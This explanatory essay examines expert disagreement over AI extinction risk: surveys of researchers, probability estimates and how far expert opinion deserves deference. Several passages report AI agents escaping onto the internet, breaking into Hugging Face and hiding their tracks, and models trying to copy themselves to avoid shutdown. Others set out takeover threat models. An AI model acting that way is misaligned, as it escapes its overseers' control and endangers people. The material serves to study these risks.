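# Expert disagreement over AI extinction risk and how much weight it should carry

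## The dispute and the two kinds of evidence about it

Researchers, executives and commentators have argued for decades about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, and their estimates of the probability cover almost the whole range. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, puts it at zero, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Guarantees '0% Chance' AI Will End the World* (2026). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put it at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. No observation can settle the matter in advance, and nobody would be left to record an extinction. Human survival to 2026 is little evidence for either side, because hardly any of the pessimists think that present systems could kill everyone. That leaves two kinds of evidence, the arguments themselves and the spread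 of opinion among people who have thought about them.

### The warnings of September 2026

The dispute reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. He wrote on the social network X that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is out. Two of his former colleagues publicly agreed, in replies reported in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue their developers' aims, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* pointed out that this figure was his own and not the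 company's. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

Coxon and Hubinger were talking about future AI systems, not the chatbots of 2026. Both fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Coxon told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction because they cannot outsmart people on the necessary scale, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030*.

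Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, told the BBC's *Newsnight* in the same week that a 10% chance within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he also said nobody knows how to estimate the chance, and that he has told CNN that people who give such probabilities are making a wild guess. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a figure of 10% can be shorthand inside AI laboratories for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. That seems the fairest reading of Hinton's number, which he did not calculate and would probably not defend over 5% or 20%.

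Sceptics answered within days. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN in a report carried by Scripps News that building a lethal virus is like assembling Lego without instructions, because temperature, sequence and surroundings all matter and one misplaced piece ruins the whole. The BBC spoke to people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and some of them answered the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", as the Albanian outlet Mesazhi reported in *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin*. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the fear was exaggerated because it lacked detail and evidence. So Coxon's post describes only some of "the people building AI". Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding a safety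 research company, attributed the mockery partly to the age of the idea. An idea's age doesn't make it false, so the mockery is weaker evidence against the warnings than it seems.

### The standard argument and where sceptics leave it

The warnings rest on an argument that its defenders state in many ways. The version below separates the steps so that critics can say exactly which steps they reject.

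1. Developers will build AI systems that outperform humans at planning, persuasion, engineering and scientific research, including research on AI.
2. Those systems will pursue goals that differ from the ones their developers meant to give them.
3. Most such goals will give a system reason to keep itself running, to gather resources and to get round anyone who might interfere.
4. The system will have the means to act on those reasons in the physical world, on a scale that could kill everyone.
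5. People will fail to notice and correct the fault in time.

The argument does not require AIs to be malicious. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, told CNN that escaped AIs would by default remake the world into a state that humans cannot survive if they had no concern for people and a goal that more computers would help them achieve.

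The probability that all five premises hold is the product of their individual probabilities, each judged assuming the earlier premises hold. Someone who gives every premise 90% arrives at 59%, while someone who gives every premise 60% arrives at about 8%, so moderate differences at each step can produce a large difference in the result. A person who gives four premises 90% but the remaining one 1% arrives below 1%. The product covers only this route to extinction, so a low figure doesn't make other routes less likely. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* explains one such route, deliberate misuse, in which a person enlists a capable AI to create a virus.

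Some sceptics reject the premise about capability. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in Paris on 16 September that large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, quotes Amjad Masad, head of the coding company Replit, who expects bottlenecks that will take years to clear. Such doubts postpone the danger more than they remove it, and LeCun himself is developing another kind of model that he thinks will get further. The evidence has also been moving against the doubters. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that AI systems were already answering mathematical problems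 that had been open for decades.

LeCun has a second objection, which would hold even if machines became much smarter than people. The French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* sets out his view that domination is a biological trait humans got from evolution and does not follow from intelligence. The same reasoning applies to self-preservation. Humans fear death because ancestors who did not fear it left fewer descendants, and a machine has no such ancestry. On this account, an AI would want to survive only if engineers made it want to, and LeCun expects them to build systems with specific objectives and structural safeguards.

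Defenders of the standard argument can accept the point about evolution. They argue that self-preservation arises as a means to other goals: a system trying to finish almost any task has a reason to avoid shutdown, which would leave the task unfinished. Hindustan Times noted that models in experiments have learned to seek power and have tried to copy themselves to another server to escape shutdown. This is some evidence that such behaviour does not need an evolutionary past, but it does not show how often or how strongly the behaviour would arise outside a laboratory. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, told the BBC that there is no real evidence that models will inevitably pursue objectives that end in human deaths, though the standard argument does not require this to be inevitable.

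Xing questions whether an AI would have the means to cause extinction. Designs for chemical weapons are already on the internet, he said, but such weapons are rare because laws and supply-chain controls work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, made a similar point about nuclear facilities, which have no connection to the public internet. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that a clever enough system could trick a person into building and releasing a virus. Soares suggested that it might use an automated laboratory. They disagree about how far the record of human attackers applies to a much more capable attacker. Xing calls the appeal to unfathomable intelligence "handwaving", and Khlaaf raises the separate objection that scientific claims must be open to disproof.

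Other critics accept that AI systems will go wrong but expect people to fix them. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI programme, told CBS News in *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* that the scenarios assume "tiny errors suddenly get amplified to catastrophic ones" while nobody tries to fix them for about a decade. Huang sees a misbehaving agent as a product that wasn't tested enough, like a faulty car or aircraft engine, according to Forbes BiH's *Umjetna inteligencija neće nas sve ubiti*. LeCun argued in Seoul in October that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no all-powerful system can appear overnight (Park Ji-eun [박지은], 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

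Both sides can cite the same episode on this point. Earlier in 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped onto the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for help with their tests, and in some cases tried to erase their tracks. Pessimists see concealment, which would prevent people from correcting an AI's behavior. Optimists can answer that people found the break-in, and that OpenAI promised tighter monitoring and paused the training of a powerful model.

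### The Statement on AI Risk

Much of the talk of an expert consensus goes back to the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures signed, including the heads of the leading American laboratories, as the news agency AFP recalled in Digital Journal's *Doomsday tech* (2026). The signatories included more than a hundred professors of AI, Hinton and his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and philosophers such as David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett.

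The sentence is about priorities, and it presupposes only that the risk is greater than zero and that people can reduce it. It gives no probability, date, mechanism or policy, and "alongside" does not mean "as likely as". Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% could sign it sincerely, since a 1% chance of losing 8.3 billion people is an expected loss of 83 million lives. Signatories have since given very different estimates. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has said 12%, the physicist Max Tegmark has said more than 90%, and Hassabis has said only that the risk is more than zero. The statement is therefore good evidence that many qualified people reject Huang's estimate of zero, but not that they accept all five premises.

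### Different questions behind the numbers

Estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. *Extinction risk* is the probability that every human dies from a given cause by a stated date. An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so the term also covers a future in which people survive but can never remove the machines that rule them. *P(doom)* is informal shorthand for a person's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, often given without a date or definition. Some people mean literal extinction by it, as Axios observed, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society.

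An expert's estimate can more than double depending on which outcome is being estimated. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave a roughly 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave a roughly 20% chance that most people would die in that period, which is still not extinction. A journalist could report either figure as his p(doom).

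Dates matter as well. Huang's zero was an answer about 2030, and Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers the decade to 2036. A person could hold both views without contradiction by expecting superintelligence in 2033. (Huang and Hubinger almost certainly do disagree, but those two numbers are not enough to prove it.)

Unstated conditions can also make researchers who agree appear to disagree. Suppose two researchers both think there is a 20% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2036, and a 50% chance that it kills everyone if built. One of them, asked how dangerous superintelligence is, says 50%. The other, asked how likely extinction is by 2036, multiplies the two figures and says 10%.

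Experts can also give the same number but mean different things. More than 270 experts consulted for the MIT AI Risk Initiative arrived at 10%, the same figure as Hinton's. But NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that their 10% was the chance of AI causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years, without further safeguards. A large enough cyberattack would meet that description without killing anyone. Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem on a larger scale.

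### First-order and higher-order evidence

Experts still disagree when they are answering the same question, and two kinds of evidence bear on their disagreement. *First-order evidence* is evidence about the question itself. Examples include Xing's point about the difficulty of assembling a virus and the cases in which models tried to escape shutdown. *Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how well someone has judged the first-order evidence, such as the fact that capable people have looked at it and disagree.

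Coxon's most quoted sentence is higher-order evidence. He reported what AI developers believe, and his report could be accurate even if the belief were false. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes much the same distinction, saying that Coxon is in a position to testify to what people in the laboratories think but that some of his other claims lie outside his expertise. Marks's remark about senior staff and the laughter the BBC met with are also higher-order evidence.

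Hinton's estimate of the risk falls sharply when he considers other people's opinions as well as his own reading of the arguments. In June 2024 he said that his own impression was above 50%, but that he came down to between 10% and 20% after taking into account the views of others, who include skeptics like LeCun.

### Prior odds, likelihood ratios and posterior odds

Probability theory supplies a rule for revising an opinion in the light of either kind of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, one chance for the claim against four chances against it. The odds before a new observation are the *prior odds*, and those after it are the *posterior odds*. Between them comes the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false:

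posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A reader might start by giving a 20% probability to the claim that superintelligence built by present methods would escape human control. She then learns of the break-in at Hugging Face. She thinks an incident of that sort had a 60% chance of happening by now if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises her odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. Next she learns that people detected the break-in and responded. She judges that half as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, which halves her odds to 3:8, or about 27%.

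A second reader, who shares Huang's view, also begins at 20%. He thinks badly tested products fail in this way whether or not superintelligence would be controllable, so he gives the break-in a likelihood ratio of 1 and stays at 20%. The two readers agree on the facts and the starting probability, and differ only over whether the break-in is evidence about controllability.

The same rule applies to charges of bad motives. Ng says that alarmist statements are good publicity for AI companies. If companies would issue warnings for publicity whether the danger were large or small, a warning has a likelihood ratio near 1 and shouldn't raise or lower anyone's estimate of the risk. But Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, as The Next Web noted in *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (2026). That makes a cynical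 warning less likely and raises the ratio, but only to the extent that AI researchers' sincere beliefs tend to be accurate. Reassurances can be discounted in the same way, since Huang sells the chips that AI companies need and Ng invests in AI companies.

A reader can multiply the likelihood ratios for successive pieces of evidence only if each ratio takes into account what she already knows. If ten researchers are alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, they are all reacting to the same event, so she shouldn't count their alarm as ten separate observations. If she has already counted the break-in itself, their alarm should carry weight only to the extent that they know something about it that she doesn't.

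## What experts say when asked, and how the question shapes the answer

People who warn about AI in the press, or mock the warnings, have chosen to speak, but surveys also reach researchers who would never have volunteered an opinion. Several teams have now surveyed thousands of them. The two best-known results seem to conflict, but they can both be right because the teams asked different questions. In one survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. In the other, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry.

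### The survey of 2,778 AI authors

The 5% comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a peer-reviewed journal two years later, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They had written to everyone they could trace who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research (five conferences and a journal). They had working email addresses for 18,459 people, of whom 2,778 (15%) replied. The team offered each respondent $50 and kept the invitation vague, so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to take part.

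Nearly all participants answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For the more general one, they had to assume that machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

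The team also gave each respondent one of three more direct questions, picking the version at random. All three opened with "What probability do you put on" and described the outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed only in the cause and the deadline:

- "future AI advances", with no deadline
- "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", with no deadline
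- "future AI advances", with the outcome coming "within the next 100 years"

The detailed figures are in the preprint of the same article, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
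| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, and the mean is their average. The means are higher here because a minority of respondents gave very high answers, which raise the mean but barely change the median. On the general question, one respondent in ten gave at least a 25% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

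The answers are not quite consistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. But respondents asked about loss of control gave a mean of 19.4%, while those asked the broader question gave 16.2%. The gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 edition of the survey had a similar gap (20.5% against 15.7%). Mentioning a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

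The general question produced a lower estimate than the direct ones. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, while the mean across the three direct versions was about 16.6%, even though nearly all the same people answered both. The general question should have produced the higher mean, because an "extremely bad" outcome covers at least as much as extinction or disempowerment, and assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist should make such an outcome more likely. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, four of them better than "extremely bad", which seems to have left less for the worst one.

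The median moved much less than the mean. It was 5% on three of the four questions, and had also been 5% on the general question in 2016 and 2022. Other answers in the survey were far more sensitive to wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance for every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that even the pooled answers are not an accurate guide.

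Newspapers overstated the result by reporting it as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. A respondent who gave 1% to extinction and 4% to permanent disempowerment would also have answered 5%. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in its *FAQ* (2025) that it isn't clear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. She adds that there is some evidence the fraction is low, because some respondents commented on other catastrophes.

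### Dietterich's objection and the reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He explained why in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published in Scientific American in early 2024. He said many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher takes for granted. He also doubted that most respondents did a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions on extinction did not specify how it would happen.

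The complaint about the assumption applies to the general question but not to the three direct ones, where a respondent who thought high-level machine intelligence would never exist could answer 0%. The medians were no lower without the assumption, so it can't explain the 5%. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because the one version that mentioned a mechanism got higher estimates.

In October 2025 Grace replied to objections of this kind, though without naming Dietterich. She doesn't claim the forecasts are reliable. She defends collecting them because people had often said that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and because governments bet on AI's future whether or not anyone has a good model of it. The first reason is stronger, because the estimates need not be accurate to show that many AI researchers take the danger seriously. She adds that half the respondents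 answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

Dietterich's refusal also illustrates a possible bias, since the remaining answers will be too high if sceptics tend to decline. Grace thinks that at most something like 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions. If the figure is 10%, they number about 1,570, or 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the median for everyone invited would fall at roughly the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which by Grace's account is also 5%.

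If the bias ran the other way, with worried researchers especially keen to reply, people who had thought about the subject should have answered differently from people who hadn't. But respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5% on the direct questions, the same as the whole group. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result. It also partly supports Dietterich, since a person who has discussed a subject a few times at most has hardly done a careful risk analysis of it.

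Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected to the choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that senior people with crowded inboxes would be less likely to reply. Grace and colleagues report that seniority made little difference among those who did reply. The missing conferences are a real limitation, though, because the 5% is the median for authors at venues that mostly publish technical work, and ethics researchers might well have answered differently.

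### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that asking researchers for probabilities is a mistake, because it treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. In June and July 2024 the team instead asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let respondents answer in their own words.

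O'Donovan's team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers on the preprint server arXiv, and offered no payment. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. It analysed 4,260 responses after excluding those that were incomplete or lacked consent. Grace puts the response rate at 4%, apparently by counting only those 4,260. Both figures are well below the 15% that AI Impacts achieved, and the team accepts that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

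O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the 3,718 replies to the open question by hand into 51 categories, assigning each reply to as many as three. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the impact on jobs at 7.1%. About 126 people, or 3.4%, raised existential risk. The team concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", whose dangers come mainly from the ways people use it.

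The 3.4% depends partly on where the team drew the lines between categories. They coded "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, and "disempowerment" at 1.0%. A researcher who fears that AI will pursue goals its developers never intended has accepted a central premise of the standard argument for extinction, but a coder could put that reply under alignment alone. Others in the same category may have meant something much milder. One worried about relying on AI for important decisions without knowing that it was "aligned with our interests", which could describe a faulty system for approving loans. If no reply fell into more than one of these three categories, together they account for 8.4%, slightly less than misinformation. So the share of researchers whose main worry was something like the standard argument is probably between 3% and 8%.

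Even 8% is a small minority, but the question measures which danger is most salient, not how likely respondents think each one is. The research organisation Rethink Priorities points out that an open question tends to pick up threats that are "top of mind". Respondents can't name a risk they have never considered, and if they can name only one, they have to leave out any others they take seriously.

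Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction this century and a 90% chance that criminals use AI to do serious harm within five years. AI Impacts would record her answer as 5%, which is its median. The London team would record her worry as malicious use. If every AI researcher held these opinions, and 3% of them named extinction anyway because they had just read a book about it, both surveys would get about the same results as they did.

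She would be ranking dangers by how likely and how close they are. If she ranked them by expected deaths, she would name extinction. A 5% chance of losing 8.3 billion people is an expected loss of 415 million, while a 90% chance of a crime wave that killed a million is an expected loss of 900,000. The two surveys would conflict only if people worried in proportion to expected deaths, and few people do.

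AI Impacts asked its respondents how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only seventh in order of extreme concern was a powerful AI causing a catastrophe because people had set its goals wrongly. The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment in the same sample was 5%.

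The London result counts against the most pessimistic picture of opinion in the field. If the typical researcher thought extinction had a 50% chance, surely far more than 3% would have named it. But the result is about as likely if the typical estimate is 5% as if it is 0.05%, since either could leave extinction near the bottom of the list.

O'Donovan and colleagues also found that views on existential risk vary with views on how capable AI will become. About half of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people across most kinds of work, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. This would be expected if many sceptics reject the standard argument's premise about capability.

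### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of a question's format comes from a survey of the public, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute's original report on its 2022 tournament. Alongside the tournament, the institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause. Their median answer was 5%.

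In a follow-up survey of the same group, the institute changed the format. It first showed participants ten other probabilities, such as a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails and a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. This time the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

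The follow-up added examples and asked for odds instead of a percentage, so it can't show how much each change contributed to the fall. Either could matter. People asked for a percentage tend to think of whole numbers between 0 and 100, and 1% already feels small. Reading about lightning strikes brings much smaller numbers to mind, and may make "1 in 1,000" feel alarmingly large even though it is only a tenth of 1%.

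Neither median deserves much trust. One of the examples was the chance that a random newborn will become president of the United States, which the institute gave as 1 in 10 million. The second median implies that human extinction by 2100 is even less likely, which few people who had thought about nuclear war or engineered viruses would accept. But if the participants had held a firm opinion near 5%, a list of examples would not have moved them so far. Most of them probably had no settled probability and formed one on the spot from whatever information was in the question.

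Whether AI researchers do the same matters a lot for the 5% median. Grace thinks the effect would be small, because someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also notes that many respondents gave answers above 10%, which can't plausibly be clumsy attempts to write a tiny number. People who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's, even though they had presumably had more time to come across other improbable events.

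Grace's argument about rounding is weaker than it looks, because the college graduates seem to have done what she considers unnatural. Their median was 5% in one format and a tiny fraction of 1% in the other. Her other two arguments are better, and AI researchers are more used to numbers than most graduates. The right test would be to give AI researchers the same list of examples and ask them for odds, but the institute's follow-up covered only the public. Until someone runs that test, the 5% is better evidence that AI researchers don't dismiss the danger than that the danger is 5% rather than, say, 0.5%.

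### Opinion in 2026

Both large surveys of AI researchers are also becoming dated. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals within about 22 years. AI systems solved open problems in 2026, nearly two decades ahead of that forecast. Respondents surprised by this progress may have changed their minds about AI's dangers, in either direction.

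More recent opinion comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, through which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks new questions of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a top record in earlier short-range forecasting tournaments). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panel members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed over a tenth of the world's population within five years.

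They answered separately for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median answers were as follows.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
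| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are probabilities of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, not of extinction. At that threshold, about 830 million people would die and nearly 7.5 billion could survive. An AI that killed everyone within five years would also meet the definition, so a consistent forecaster's probability of such sudden extinction can't be higher than her answer to this question, and it should usually be much lower. Some panel members doubted that deaths would ever reach the threshold, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first.

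The difference between the panel's 10% and AI Impacts' 5% also does not show that experts have become twice as worried. AI Impacts asked respondents to include permanent disempowerment, which could happen with few deaths, and in the direct questions they had to allow for the possibility that AI never becomes very capable. The panel's 10% assumes rapid progress. If a reader accepted both of the panel's figures for 2100 and thought there was a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress, her overall estimate would be 4%. If she raised the chance of rapid progress to 75%, her estimate would rise to 8%, even though she had not changed her mind about how dangerous AI would be in either case.

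The threshold for a catastrophe affects experts' estimates even more than the speed of progress does. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median expert put the probability at 62%. The forecasters were most often thinking of cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Depending on the threshold, a journalist could describe the same panel as expecting an AI disaster or as thinking one unlikely.

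Estimates can also rise when experts consider dangers one at a time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the MIT consultation of 272 experts, who assessed 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Losses above $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be at least 85%. The forecasting panel's experts gave a much lower estimate for about the same period. They put the chance of a major harm event by 2050 at 62%, and gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it came by then, would come by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031.

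Part of this gap may have an innocent explanation, since the 18 risks overlap (one cyberattack could count under several) and gradual losses from unemployment might reach $100 billion without any single event. But a person who rates 24 risks one at a time never has to check whether the answers add up to a believable total. When the MIT experts assumed that people would take practical precautions, they also gave much lower ratings, and only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%.

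### A survey of people who work on existential risk

The highest figures of 2026 come from a much smaller group. In February, before the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

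The closest comparison is AI Impacts' question about the next 100 years, which had a median of 5%. The two questions have similar outcomes and deadlines, though the summit's question also covered causes other than AI. Some of the difference may come from how people interpreted "disempowerment". One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not even make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

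Most of the difference, though, probably comes from who attended. The attendees were leading figures in the effort to reduce existential risk, and people seldom devote a career to a danger they consider negligible. This kind of selection can produce a high median even if nobody in the field has judged the evidence badly or influenced anyone else. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 2% and the other 100 put it at 30%. If one in a hundred of the first group and half of the second go to work on existential risk, the field will consist of 9 people who say 2% and 50 who say 30%. Its median estimate will be 30%, although the median among all 1,000 researchers is 2%.

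The Centre for Effective Altruism ran the summit and chose whom to invite, which added another layer of selection. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. One critic complained that the organisers had picked people partly because they shared a particular outlook, and had given them essays by its leading figures. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading any of the essays.

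Selection can lower estimates as well. A young scientist who believes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to work on making it more capable, so the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed may be less worried than equally talented people who chose other careers. Nor does self-selection make the summit's attendees wrong. They may be more worried than most people partly because they know more about the subject, as oncologists are about cancer.

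The summit survey can't show whether attendees became alarmed because they had studied the arguments closely, or studied the arguments closely because they were already alarmed. AI Impacts' data have the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. Respondents who had thought more about the risks of AI tended to put a higher probability on extremely bad outcomes, but nobody had measured their opinions before they started thinking about those risks.

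## Who counts as an expert on an event without precedent

The median AI author in AI Impacts' survey put the risk at 5%, and the median attendee at the Summit on Existential Security put it at 25%. Anyone who wants to rely on experts has to decide which group, if either, counts as expert. Relying on an expert usually means *deference*, or adopting someone's opinion because it is theirs and not because their reasons persuade you. Deference works well with doctors and electricians because people without their training can still see whether the patient recovers or the lights come on, but nobody has a visible record of being right about human extinction.

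In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how novices who can't rely on their own opinions about a subject can choose between two experts who disagree. An expert in Goldman's strong sense has many true beliefs about the subject's main questions and the skills to answer new ones. An expert in his weaker sense need only know the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it. Many people can show that they are experts on AI extinction risk in the weaker sense, but nobody can show it in the strong sense because nobody yet knows which beliefs about the main question are true.

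### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
2. the agreement of other experts
3. appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and prizes
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Expert arguments usually rest on claims that a novice can't check, so she has to judge how well each expert argues instead. Goldman thinks it is a fair sign that one expert knows more if he answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, though a polished debater can fake this. In the AI dispute, each side answers the other's main points, as Xing and Larsen did on lethal viruses, and neither clearly argues better.

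The arguments are easier to follow than those in most technical disputes. A reader needs no training in machine learning to see why a system might avoid shutdown so that it can finish a task. Neither she nor the experts can check whether future systems will behave that way. So she can use the arguments to find which steps people disagree about, but not to arrive at a probability.

Counting heads is tempting, but a second expert's agreement adds something only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. Once a novice knows what the first expert thinks, the second contributes:

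probability that she agrees with him if the claim is true ÷ probability that she agrees with him if the claim is false

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% probability, or odds of 1:4. If the first expert's belief in it has a likelihood ratio of 2, the reader's odds rise to 2:4, a probability of 33%. If the second expert would agree with the first 80% of the time when he is right and 40% of the time when he is wrong, her agreement also has a ratio of 2, and the reader's probability rises to 50%. If she would agree with him 80% of the time either way, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 33%. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that even a thousand of them add no evidence to the guru's own belief.

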